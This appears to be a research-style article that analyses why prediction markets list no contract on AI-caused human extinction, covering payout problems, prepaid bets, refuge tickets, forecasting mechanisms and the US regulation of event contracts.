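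Polymarket's offshore exchange depends less on its own staff, but it still needs people. Someone has to propose that humanity is extinct, and holders of the UMA token have to vote if anyone disputes it. As Astral Codex Ten explains, voters have a reason to be honest because the token loses value if people stop trusting the system, and that reason disappears when nobody will ever use the system again. The blockchain also runs on computers that need electricity and maintenance.

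A programmer could avoid the need for a proposer by writing a contract that settles as Yes if no human responds for a month. The program might then move digital dollars into Anna's account if the computers stayed on, but nobody could spend them. The rule could also pay out by mistake after a long internet failure.

In practice, an exchange could only settle the contract as No. That makes the forecasts hard to judge, because traders who greatly underestimated the risk would have the same perfect record as those who judged it correctly. It may also conflict with US rules, which require exchanges to settle contracts reliably.

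The problem is different if a few people survive. If the contract required the death of all humans, No would win even if only one village survived, but almost everyone who had bought No would be dead. An exchange could avoid this by setting a lower threshold, such as the death of 99% of the population, but someone would then have to establish how many people had died.

Somebody would also have to establish the cause. A person might have used an AI system to design a virus, or an automated warning system might have led generals to start a nuclear war. The survivors could reasonably disagree about whether AI had caused either disaster, and the evidence might be on computers that no longer worked. Polymarket's procedure has trouble with much easier questions, such as whether President Zelensky had worn a suit, which is on Astral Codex Ten's list of disputed results from 2026.

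### Disasters after which money still matters

*Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, another forum post, disputes that uncollectable winnings are the main obstacle. It argues that humanity might survive many of the disasters in question, or take a long time to die out, as in a nuclear winter that causes one failure after another. Markets would probably collapse, but not certainly. The bigger problem, according to the post, is that people think irrationally about these risks and markets do little to correct that.

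The objection holds for many disasters, but a slow extinction would help Anna only if the contract could pay early, which it can't do if its terms require everyone to be dead. Terms based on an earlier stage of the disaster might allow early payment, but they would describe a different event, and many disasters that reach that stage would stop short of extinction.

How far the payoff problem extends depends on what money would be worth afterwards. Let *p* be the chance of the disaster, and let *u* be the value to Anna of a dollar after it, compared with a dollar if it doesn't happen. A dollar in savings is hers in both cases, so its average value to her is *pu* + (1 − *p*). A Yes pays only after the disaster, so its average value is *pu*. If the exchange pays full interest, the most she should give for a Yes, in dollars, is:

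*pu* ÷ (*pu* + 1 − *p*)

For extinction, *u* is zero and so is the price. If the disaster leaves money as useful as before, *u* is 1 and the price equals *p*. Between these cases, the price is above zero but below *p*. With a 10% risk, a trader who expects dollars to be worth half as much afterwards would pay about 5 cents for a contract that pays $1.

The price can also be higher than the probability. After a long power failure, Anna might have lost her income and need money more than usual. If a dollar were worth twice as much to her then, she would pay about 18 cents for each dollar of insurance against that 10% risk. Readers who treated the price as a probability would overestimate the danger, just as they would if they estimated the chance of a house fire from the cost of home insurance.

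A price with these errors is still much more useful than a price of zero, because it rises when traders think the risk has risen. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might close banks and ruin the dollar, so the price of a contract on it would be hard to interpret. But if an AI-assisted attack killed a thousand people, almost all traders would still be alive, news organisations would report the attack and the exchange could pay the winners within days. The payoff problem therefore can't explain why no contract on such an attack has been found.

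## Can a bet on extinction be restructured so that it pays?

A bet on extinction can pay if the person who expects extinction gets the money up front and repays it if humanity survives. At least two such bets are running, both between private individuals. An exchange can't easily copy them, because it would have to trust strangers to repay the money. Other proposals pay out on an event milder than extinction, or on what other forecasters predict.

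### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks it fanciful to fear that AI will end the world, but Eliezer Yudkowsky does fear it. In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In a prepaid bet like this, the person who expects survival pays first and gets the money back with a premium if the world is still there. If Yudkowsky is right, he still benefits from the bet because he can spend the $100 before the world ends.

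Prepayment also makes the bet easier to settle, because nobody owes anything if the world ends. The two men only have to agree that it hasn't ended, and the test is whether biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If either man dies, his heirs take over his side. One clause makes Caplan the winner if a person deliberately uses AI to end the world. He wrote that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could never collect afterward.

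Caplan (2026) announced a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Caplan says nobody else tried to make the bet with him in the nine years between the two.

Both bets double Caplan's money after inflation if he wins, but the second does it much faster. Doubling in *n* years is an annual return of 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

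| Bet | Prepaid | Owed in 2030, before inflation adjustment | Length | Real return a year | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | about 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Caplan and Colburn | $250 | $500 | about 3.7 years | 20.6% | 40% |

The last column compares each bet with an investment that returns 5% a year after inflation. In 3.7 years, $250 would grow to about $299 (250 × 1.05^3.7). The bet gives Caplan $500 if the world survives and nothing otherwise, so its average payout is $500 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of extinction. That equals $299 when 1 − *p* is 299 ÷ 500, or about 60%, so *p* is about 40%. On this calculation, Caplan should want the bet if he puts the risk below 40%, and Colburn should want it if he puts the risk higher. The calculation leaves out the chance that Colburn doesn't pay.

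It also treats the $299 as money Caplan could enjoy even if the world ended. That is roughly right if he would otherwise have spent the $250 right away. But if he would have saved it until 2030, extinction would make his savings as worthless as Colburn's promise. In that case, the bet beats any investment that returns less than 20.6% a year, however likely he thinks extinction is. Ben was in the same position when he compared a No contract with Treasury bills.

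Colburn's side of the bet has a similar weakness. If a bank would lend him $250 at 5% above inflation, he would owe it about $299 in 2030, and nothing if everyone were dead. The loan would leave him about $200 better off than the bet if the world survived, and just as well off if it didn't. So however sure he is of extinction, the bet makes financial sense only if he can't borrow for less than about 20% a year above inflation. Some people can't borrow at a lower rate, and a public bet also shows others that the pessimist means what he says. But the terms two people agree on may depend more on the cost of borrowing than on the chance of extinction. Caplan described his first bet as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

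Caplan also says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their own view seriously. This inference seems hasty, because someone who puts the risk at 30% still expects a 70% chance of having to live with the debt.

### Why an exchange can't pay first

Suppose Kalshi tried to list the Colburn bet, with Ben in Caplan's place and Anna in Colburn's. Ben pays in $250 and is due $500 if humanity survives. Under full collateral, the exchange must hold the whole $500 from the start, so Anna has to add $250 of her own. That leaves her with $250 less to spend before the end, whereas the original bet would have given her $250 more. The prepaid bet is now the same as the plain extinction contract with No at 50 cents, and Anna has no reason to buy Yes.

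The exchange could instead give Ben's $250 to Anna now and collect $500 from her in 2030. But the clearing house would owe Ben the $500 even if Anna didn't pay, and she would probably have spent the $250, since she made the bet to have money to spend before then. She could offer her house as security and keep living in it, but a bank would accept the same house for a mortgage, probably on better terms.

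Regulators worry about unpaid losses too. When someone trades through a broker, the broker covers any losses the customer fails to pay. People who trade directly with a clearing house have no broker to do this. Staff at the CFTC (2025) asked in a request for comment whether these traders' unpaid losses might fall on the clearing house's other members.

On 3 December 2026 the agency proposed new rules for these direct customers, which would still let them trade without a broker, according to The Block. UA.News' *US regulator proposes protections for prediction market clients*, which relays a CoinDesk article, adds that they could make only fully collateralised trades and might no longer be able to use credit cards as collateral. The public has 60 days to comment. Kalshi already requires full collateral, so its customers might notice little change, but if the rules are adopted, no registered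 exchange could drop that requirement in order to offer direct customers prepaid bets.

The agency had seemed open to looser rules in March, when it asked whether exchanges should offer event contracts on margin (PolicyRisk, *CFTC Seeks Ideas on Regulating Bets in Prediction Markets Nationwide*, 2026). Margin would let traders deposit only part of what they could lose. Anna's deposit would be smaller, but she would still be paying money in at the start, when she wants to take money out. A broker could lend her the difference, but that would be a personal loan to someone who expects never to repay it.

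A permissionless exchange would also have to hold the full sum, because it runs as a program on a blockchain and can't take a debtor to court.

### Tickets to a shelter

In *Refuge Markets*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed that people trade tickets to a shelter, which they would still want just before extinction. He imagined a refuge hidden in a mine, with years of food and power. It would house forty skilled hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Each ticket would give an amateur a place for a set period. The operator would auction the tickets years ahead, and holders could resell them.

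The price of a refuge ticket would rise when people feared a disaster, but it would also rise with general wealth or the local economy. To separate these effects, Hanson suggested building a matching resort near each refuge, equally basic but with little protection. His example in *Compare Refuge, Resort* is a cheap hotel near an airport with a refuge dug below it. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would then indicate how much people feared a disaster.

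Suppose a month at the resort is worth $1,000 to a typical buyer, and a place in the refuge during a disaster is worth $100,000. If the chance of a disaster that month is 1%, a refuge ticket is worth about $2,000, or two resort tickets. If the chance rises to 2%, it is worth about $3,000, or three resort tickets. The rise in the price ratio would show that traders had become more worried. But nobody could work out the probability from the ratio without knowing the value of a place in the refuge, which no market would reveal. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly objected that the ticket's price depends on much besides the end of the world and would give a biased estimate.

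Hanson cared more about comparing policies. An operator could sell some tickets valid only if a government started a certain geoengineering programme, and others valid only if it didn't. If the ratio was lower for the first kind, it would mean traders thought the programme made a serious disaster less likely. The same method could compare the world with and without a pause in AI development.

The tickets must be worth something in an emergency, but another commenter predicted that people in power would confiscate them. Hanson addressed a similar worry, that the refuge's staff might turn ticket holders away. He replied that the tickets would have a useful price as long as holders had a substantial chance of admission. The comparison between policies would be wrong only if traders expected staff to be less honest under one policy than the other. He also proposed selling several tickets of different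 priority for each place, in case some holders couldn't arrive in time.

The price of a place in the refuge reflects only the risk of disasters in which the refuge helps, which limits its use for AI-caused extinction. A refuge might save people from a pandemic someone designed with an AI system. But if AI killed everyone, including the people underground, a place in the refuge would be worth no more than a room at the resort. The ratio of their prices would therefore stay at one whether traders thought such an extinction impossible or almost certain.

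A refuge would also have to exist before an exchange could list anything. Hanson estimated that a shelter for 36 people, with supplies for four years, would cost $2 million, or just under $14,000 per person per year. He didn't expect ticket sales to cover the costs, and hoped sponsors would pay for the information and the better chance of human survival. Once tickets were trading, Kalshi or Polymarket could list event contracts on ticket prices, and these contracts would settle in the ordinary way before any disaster. Hanson thought futures on a physical service like this would avoid anti-gambling laws.

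### Betting on a smaller disaster

An exchange could use its existing systems to run a contract on a survivable catastrophe, collecting full collateral from both sides and paying the winners. Some versions might involve activities that can get a contract barred in the US, which include terrorism and war, according to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026). A contract on a terrorist attack planned with AI would be more likely to be barred than one on a power failure caused by a faulty AI system.

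A reader could then estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying two numbers:

chance of extinction = chance of the catastrophe × chance that the catastrophe goes on to kill everyone

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AI causes a major catastrophe trades at 2 cents, implying a 2% chance, and the reader judges that between 10% and 50% of such catastrophes would end in extinction. The reader's estimate of the chance of extinction is then between 0.2% and 1%. Traders have staked money only on the 2%, and the fivefold range comes entirely from the reader's judgment about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Two people who disagreed about extinction before the contract opened could accept its price and still disagree.

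The 2% is unreliable too. On a contract that runs for a year and pays no interest, the cost of locking up money can by itself hold the price of Yes at a few cents, as it seems to have done with the contract on the return of Jesus. The price also leaves out catastrophes that kill everyone before the exchange can pay, because buyers would ignore them. If half of the catastrophes covered by the contract were of this kind, a true 2% chance would produce a price of about 1 cent, and multiplying by 50% would give 0.5% instead of the correct 1%. The calculation would miss any extinction that came without a smaller disaster first.

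Prices could help estimate the second number if an exchange listed the same contract at several death tolls, as Kalshi does with bitcoin prices. Suppose Yes costs 8 cents for an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 1,000 people and 4 cents for one that kills at least 100,000. Those prices would imply that a disaster that reaches the first death toll has a 50% chance of reaching the second. If the price kept halving with each further hundredfold increase in the death toll, the implied chance of 8 billion deaths would be about 0.7%.

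That extrapolation assumes a power law, in which multiplying the death toll by a fixed amount always divides its probability by the same factor. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, found that many types of disaster seem to follow one. For wars and earthquakes, the pattern implies that most of the expected harm comes from extreme events that would kill most people on Earth. He also warned that a large disruption can cause social collapse, a loss of productivity out of proportion to the damage, which could make the largest disasters deadlier than smaller ones would lead us to expect. However, the last isolated survivors might be unusually hard to kill. The largest death toll priced in the example is 1/80,000 of the world's population, and there is no history of AI disasters to check the pattern against.

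Caplan also has a private bet of this survivable kind. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if certain extreme economic outcomes occur by the end of 2044. Caplan himself judges whether they plausibly occurred. Two people who trust each other can let the likely loser decide, but an exchange would need a source that strangers accept.

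### Paying forecasters to agree with each other

Another approach is to pay people before anyone knows the answer, by comparing their forecasts with other people's. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a simple version in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). An organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and those who come closest win the largest prizes. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, each forecaster can best predict its median by honestly trying to answer the question.

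But forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, three people must estimate how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick web search, or all build careful models and arrive at 500 million. In each case, no one would gain by changing their answer alone. But if the others know that at least one person always does the work, they have to do it too in order to match.

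The researchers tested reciprocal scoring in two studies. In one, they randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the real outcome, or to a control group with neither incentive. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under ordinary scoring, and both groups beat the control group. In the other study, they asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The researchers considered the resulting ranking of the policies sound even in hindsight, but they had no definite answer to score it against.

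In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for extinction and similar risks. The accuracy test partly supports this, but it could only use questions whose answers could be checked. The method also depends on each forecaster trusting the other group's judgement, which is why organisers recruit people with strong records. No one has a record of predicting extinctions, so a forecaster who privately fears AI may score best by guessing that the other group is less worried and reporting a lower number.

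Secret knowledge causes a related problem. A forecaster who learns something alarming about an AI system will earn more by ignoring it unless she expects the other team to know it too. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But if the information is confined to one AI company and each person's chance is 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that all of them miss it. Traders on an ordinary market would profit from such knowledge, and that incentive is a large part of the reason to have a market.

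*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market meant to reward new information directly. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market may close at random. If the chance of closing is 2% each time, it will collect 50 forecasts on average. The last forecast is then used in place of the actual outcome. Earlier forecasters gain if they moved the estimate closer to that last forecast and lose if they moved it away, while the last few receive a flat fee.

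Let *q*₀ be the previous forecast, *q* the new one and *r* the final one. The score for the new forecast is:

*r* ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*₀))

Suppose the estimate of extinction stands at 5%, Clara raises it to 10%, and the market closes at 12%. At $100 per point, she earns about $3.56. If later forecasters instead bring it back to 5%, she loses about $1.67.

This market avoids the last-day problem of reselling extinction contracts because nobody knows which forecast will be the last. Clara could still try to mislead the forecasters who follow her, but if enough of them bring independent information, she will have too little influence on the final forecast to profit from lying. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

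The proof assumes that people with the same information would hold the same view. This describes the argument over AI poorly, since Andreessen and Yudkowsky have access to many of the same facts and still come to opposite conclusions. The proof also requires forecasters' information to be independent given the truth, but people who follow AI closely tend to read the same papers and talk to each other. If Clara expects sceptics to arrive after her, she should report what they will say.

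Few people have tested methods of this kind, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe the results as mixed. In one apparent success, a market predicted whether scientific findings would replicate and was right about 75% of the time. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected payment based on the real results, so *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, does not count the case as evidence. It calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble without fundamental value and says there is no other reason to expect such a market to work. The equilibrium proof does provide some reason, but only for forecasters who meet its assumptions.

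Kalshi or Polymarket would have trouble using either method. Both methods need a sponsor to fund the rewards, whereas traders on an exchange win each other's money. A contract that settled on its own closing price would also encourage manipulation, as Polymarket's side bet on the Jesus contract did, and US rules require exchanges to guard against that.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. An exchange could adapt the idea by listing a contract on whether the median estimate of extinction risk in a named survey of AI researchers will be above 10% in 2028. Using an outside survey to settle the contract would make it easier to list, and the winners would be alive to spend their money. But the price would forecast expert opinion, so it would not reflect a danger that the experts had missed. Some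 of the researchers might also buy contracts before answering the survey, which would give them a financial stake in its result.

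## Does US law forbid a contract on AI-caused extinction?

US law probably doesn't forbid a contract on AI-caused extinction, though no court or regulator appears to have considered one. The law lets the CFTC bar event contracts that involve crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. An extinction contract that doesn't specify how AI kills everyone doesn't clearly involve any of these. A bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 would ban contracts on the death of an individual, but it isn't law yet, and it is debatable whether those words cover the death of everybody.

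Contracts on smaller AI disasters would have more informative prices, but they face more legal trouble because many such disasters would begin with a crime.

### What the statute covers

The Commodity Exchange Act is the main federal statute on futures and other derivatives. Congress added a "special rule" for event contracts, section 5c(c)(5)(C), in 2010. It was part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Under the special rule, the CFTC may bar a contract if the contract involves a listed activity and the agency determines that it is contrary to the public interest. The Congressional Research Service reproduces the list:

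- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- similar activities that the CFTC adds by rule

The first five are the enumerated activities. Death, disasters, extinction and AI are not on the list.

Congress excluded onions and cinema box-office receipts by name from the Act's definition of a commodity, as the CFTC notes in its June proposal. But for the enumerated activities, Congress left the decision to the CFTC, which "may determine" that a contract is against the public interest.

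An extinction contract would still have to follow the Act's general rules for exchanges. The Act's definition of a swap includes a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Appeals courts disagree about whether sports contracts are swaps. Extinction would seem to fit the definition more easily than a sports result, because it would end all economic activity.

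### How the CFTC has used its power

In 2011 the CFTC turned the list into a flat ban with Rule 40.11, which prohibits registered exchanges from listing any contract that involves, relates to or references an enumerated activity. The rule's text doesn't require the agency to find that the particular contract would harm the public interest. Whether the statute allows such a ban is disputed, and the agency never relied on the rule alone. Both times it issued an order against a contract, it made a separate finding on the public interest.

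Both orders concerned elections. In 2012 the agency barred the exchange Nadex from listing political contracts. In 2023 it barred Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. Kalshi had argued that these contracts involved elections, which aren't on the list. The agency answered that trading them was itself gaming, and also an unlawful activity, since many states prohibit betting on elections. It added that the contracts had no use for hedging or pricing and could undermine election integrity.

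Kalshi sued the CFTC and won in 2024. A federal district court in Washington held that a contract involves an enumerated activity only if the event it is about relates to that activity. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

The ruling helps the case for an extinction contract because the agency must now consider whether the extinction itself falls within the list. Under the agency's theory, the act of betting could bring a contract within the list whatever the bet was about, so a state law against wagers on deaths or disasters might have been enough to make an extinction contract "involve" unlawful activity.

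Exchanges sometimes withdraw a contract rather than fight the CFTC over it. In 2020 the agency began a review of ErisX's contracts on American football games, and its staff drafted an order against them. ErisX withdrew the contracts before the commissioners voted. In January 2025 another exchange refused the agency's request to suspend two sports contracts during a review, and the agency took no action. Sports and election contracts bring in enough money to justify a legal fight, but an extinction contract that earned a few hundred dollars in fees would not, so a letter from the agency might be enough to make an exchange withdraw it.

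The CFTC tried to settle the argument in 2024 by proposing a rule that would have declared every contract on an enumerated activity contrary to the public interest. The proposal also defined gaming to include election contracts. The agency's leadership changed after the 2024 presidential election, and it withdrew the proposal on 4 February 2026, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). On 10 June it proposed to review contracts one by one instead. The Congressional Research Service found that the new leadership had not begun any reviews under Rule 40.11 by then.

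### The final rule of December 2026

Under the rule that the CFTC approved on 4 December 2026, the agency first decides whether a contract involves an enumerated activity. If it does, the agency then decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026).

The first step follows the court's reasoning in the Kalshi case. A contract involves an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines how the contract settles. A contract on whether two countries will go to war, or whether an army will capture a town, therefore involves war. A contract on the price of oil doesn't, even though a war would push the price up.

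For the second step, EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) lists what the agency will consider. Two factors can count in a contract's favour. One is hedging, which means using a contract to offset a possible loss, as an airline does when it fixes the price of its fuel in advance. The other is price discovery, which means that trading produces a price other people can use in their own decisions. On the other side, the agency will look at

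- problems with settling the contract reliably
- the risk that traders will manipulate it or disrupt the market
- the chance that insiders will misuse confidential information
- the strain on the exchange's systems for enforcing its own rules.

The agency says it will weigh all of these together. Its June proposal had more detail on the weights. A "reasonable potential" for hedging or pricing would count strongly in a contract's favour, but a contract without either could still pass if it produced "economically useful or otherwise meaningful information". The agency would also consider whether a ban would push trading to less regulated exchanges abroad. One example of a settlement problem was a contract without clear, objective criteria for the result.

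This test is more generous than the one the agency applied to Kalshi's election contracts. The Kalshi test derived from one used before 2000, which required an exchange to show that people could be expected to use a contract for hedging or pricing "on more than an occasional basis". Nobody can hedge against extinction, so an exchange would have had almost no way to defend an extinction contract under the pre-2000 test. Under the new one, it could at least argue that a price on extinction is meaningful information.

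The agency expects contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail in the overwhelming majority of cases. The June proposal had called such contracts "highly likely" to fail, and contracts on unlawful activity "likely" to fail, except those on crime rates across a general area over a long period.

The review has a fixed timetable:

1. The agency must begin within 10 days of the contract's listing.
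2. By day 15, it must send the exchange its concerns in writing.
3. By day 30, the exchange may reply and offer changes or safeguards.
4. By day 60, the agency's Director of Market Oversight may make a recommendation, if the General Counsel agrees. The exchange has until day 70 to respond.
5. By day 90, the Commission may issue a final order.

Only the exchange can extend the 90 days, by asking for more time or agreeing to it. If the Commission issues no order by the deadline, the new rule lets the contract stay listed, whereas the text of the 2011 rule banned a contract on an enumerated activity even if the Commission did nothing.

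The rule takes effect 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so early February 2027 at the earliest. Until then the 2011 rule applies, including its blanket ban, even though the agency said in June that it did not think the statute authorised such bans.

The new rule may not last. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accused industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the Act and restricting themselves with red tape. Lowenstein Sandler reports that state attorneys general have argued that the CFTC lacks a quorum because only one commissioner is serving. They were objecting to a different proposal, but anyone challenging this rule could make the same argument. A future Commission could also replace the rule, as this one is replacing the 2011 rule. An exchange that listed a contract running to 2030 would have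 to consider that the rule might change before the contract ended.

### The DEATH BETS Act

On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, a bill that would take some of these decisions away from the CFTC. Its sponsors are Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and John Curtis, a Republican from Utah. Public anger over contracts on military strikes and on the fate of foreign leaders helped build support for the bill.

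The bill would bar registered exchanges and clearing houses from handling two kinds of contract. The first, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026), is any contract that expressly references terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or similar activities that the CFTC may add by rule. The second is any contract that, when listed, is "reasonably expected to resolve principally based on the death of an individual". Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* that this second ban would apply even if the contract's wording did not mention death.

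The bill contains no public-interest test for either kind of contract, so an exchange couldn't avoid the ban by showing that a contract was useful. This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* points out that a later Commission couldn't lift the ban by changing its own rules either.

The Senate narrowed the bill before passing it. According to CryptoPotato's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*, Schiff's March draft would have banned contracts that involved or related to terrorism, assassination or war, whereas the Senate's version requires an express reference to one of them. The draft's clause on death would also have applied to contracts that correlated closely with a death, but the Senate's version requires the contract's result to depend mainly on the death. The amendment that made these changes also states that the bill doesn't affect whether contracts on the statute's other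 listed activities, such as gaming, are allowed.

The House has not passed the bill, and a search in early December found no report of a vote there. A companion bill by Mike Levin, a California Democrat, had been in a subcommittee since 3 April, but it gained a third cosponsor the day before the Senate vote. The Senate's version expires if the House doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

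Kalshi already claims to follow a similar policy. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote on X in February 2026, "We don't list markets directly tied to death." This is the closest thing to a stated reason for the absence of an extinction contract, which would be directly tied to death. But Mansour was answering criticism of other contracts, and his statement doesn't show whether the policy comes from legal advice, concern about public anger or his own sense of decency.

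### Three possible contracts

We found no ruling or legal commentary on AI disaster contracts, so we inferred the results in this table from the wording of the rules.

| Contract | 2011 rule, still in force | Final rule, from 2027 | DEATH BETS Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | Unclear | Probably not on the list | Unclear |
| An AI-run cyberattack kills 1,000 people | Probably banned | Probably on the list, and at serious risk of failing | Unclear |
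| Terrorists use AI to release a pathogen | Banned | On the list, and almost certain to fail | Banned |

Each contract would pay $1 if the event happened by the end of 2030.

### The contract on extinction

The extinction contract would pay if AI killed every human, whether that happened during a war, after a terrorist asked AI for help, or in some way unrelated to either. On the court's reading of "involve", which the CFTC has now adopted, the contract therefore involves extinction rather than war or terrorism, just as Kalshi's contracts involved elections.

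Unlawful activity is the category most likely to bar the contract. Killing people is a crime in every state, so the agency could argue that the contract settles on a crime. An exchange could reply that criminal law applies to people and companies, not to AI systems. If an AI system killed everyone against its makers' wishes, the makers might have been reckless, or they might have broken no law. The contract would pay in either case, so its result would not depend on whether anyone had committed a crime.

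The exchange could improve its legal position by adding a clause like the one in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, so that the contract would settle as No if a person caused the extinction on purpose. This would exclude terrorism and most of the ways war or murder could lead to extinction. But it would also exclude part of the risk that people want to measure, and someone would have to determine what the person had intended.

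The CFTC could close the gap by using its power to add "similar" activities to the list. Mass killing is plausibly similar to terrorism and war. But the agency would first have to make a new rule, and there is no sign that it plans to.

If the agency did decide that the contract involved a crime, the exchange would have a weak case at the second step. Nobody could use the contract to hedge, and the exchange would struggle to show that trading produced meaningful information, because the price wouldn't follow the risk. The exchange would also have to admit that nobody could settle the contract as Yes.

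The exchange would have one good argument for allowing the contract. People object to bets on assassination partly because a killer could profit from one, and the CFTC wrote in June that profiting from a possible assassination is against the public interest. Nobody could profit from a payout on human extinction, so holding Yes contracts would give a trader no reason to want it.

Until the new rule takes effect, the exchange would also have to consider the looser wording of the 2011 rule. A contract on AI killing everyone could "relate to" unlawful activity or war even if its payout depended on neither. If the exchange read that wording literally, it might prefer to wait until February. A challenge to the listing seems unlikely, though, since the agency hasn't begun any reviews under its present leadership and no longer believes in the flat ban.

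The DEATH BETS Act would raise a different question about whether a contract on everyone's death depends on "the death of an individual". Read literally, the phrase refers to one person. The bill's history gives this narrow reading some support, because the senators removed broader language about death and Schiff called the result "a targeted fix of a single pressing problem".

There are also good arguments for a broad reading. Under the Dictionary Act, a statute on how to interpret other federal statutes, singular words include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. On the Senate floor, Schiff criticised "a system that would reward betting on a mass casualty event", which suggests that he wanted to prohibit bets on mass deaths as well as individual ones. An extinction contract also depends, in a sense, on one person's death, since it can't pay out while anyone is alive.

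An exchange probably couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that an extinction contract for 2030 isn't "reasonably expected to resolve" on a death, even though most people expect humans to survive and the contract to settle as No. If that argument worked, exchanges could also offer bets on the death of any healthy young person, and the ban would mainly protect people who were already likely to die.

A court could accept either reading of "an individual". A cautious exchange would probably assume the broad one, because it would gain little from testing the narrow one.

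### The contract on a cyberattack

Breaking into computer systems is a federal crime, so a contract on a deadly cyberattack comes much closer to fitting the list. If people ordered the attack and used AI to carry it out, the contract would settle on the outcome of a crime. If a foreign government ordered it, the attack might also count as an act of war, which would make the contract even less likely to be allowed.

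An attack that an AI system began without instructions is harder to classify because, as with extinction, there might be no person who had committed a crime. But a contract on "an AI-run cyberattack" would pay whether or not the system had been instructed to attack, and most people would describe its subject as hacking. The CFTC could reasonably argue that this was enough for the contract to involve crime. The exception in the June proposal wouldn't help, because it was for crime rates over a long period, not a single attack.

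The exchange would have much better arguments at the second step than for extinction. A hospital group that feared such an attack could spend $20,000 on a million Yes contracts at 2 cents each. If the attack happened, the group would receive $1 million to help replace equipment and cover lost income. Insurers and electricity companies could use the contract the same way. Governments might also find the price useful as a forecast, because it would respond to the risk.

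Two changes could make the contract safer to list. First, it could cover AI failures from any cause, including faulty software, so that its result no longer depended on a crime. It would then resemble a contract on accidents at power stations. Second, it could measure the damage in dollars or hours without electricity instead of deaths. For example, a contract that pays if an AI failure leaves ten million people without power for a day doesn't depend principally on whether anyone dies. This change would probably also put the contract outside the DEATH BETS Act, unless the senators' second category covered it indirectly.

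The changes would make the contract's price a worse guide to the risk of extinction. An accidental power failure is weak evidence of whether an AI system might set out to kill people, and two equally costly disasters could have very different death tolls. Still, the price would give some information about how well people were controlling AI, and the present rules appear to allow such a contract.

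### The contract on a pathogen

The third contract, on terrorists using AI to release a pathogen, has almost no chance of being allowed. Its result depends directly on an act of terrorism, one of the enumerated activities. The 2011 rule bans it. The final rule would give the exchange a review, but the CFTC has said it expects nearly all such reviews to end in a ban. The DEATH BETS Act would ban the contract without a review, because its terms expressly mention terrorism.

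An exchange could try to avoid the bill by replacing "terrorists" with "any person". The contract would then not expressly refer to terrorism, and if it paid on the release of the pathogen rather than on deaths, the second ban might not apply either. This rewording would have helped much less under Schiff's March draft, which covered contracts that merely related to terrorism.

The final rule would be harder to avoid, because the CFTC looks at what determines the contract's result. Releasing a dangerous pathogen on purpose is a crime whatever the attacker's motive. The exchange would have moved its contract from a category that nearly always fails to one the agency considered likely to fail.

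A contract on any outbreak of an engineered pathogen, deliberate or accidental, would have a better chance. A laboratory accident could settle it as Yes, so a Yes result would not require a crime. Health agencies could probably confirm an outbreak before they identified who was responsible, but they might never find out whether AI had helped to design the pathogen. A contract that required proof of AI's involvement could therefore fail for lack of a clear result, while one without that requirement would no longer be a contract on AI.

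### Could traders manipulate these contracts?

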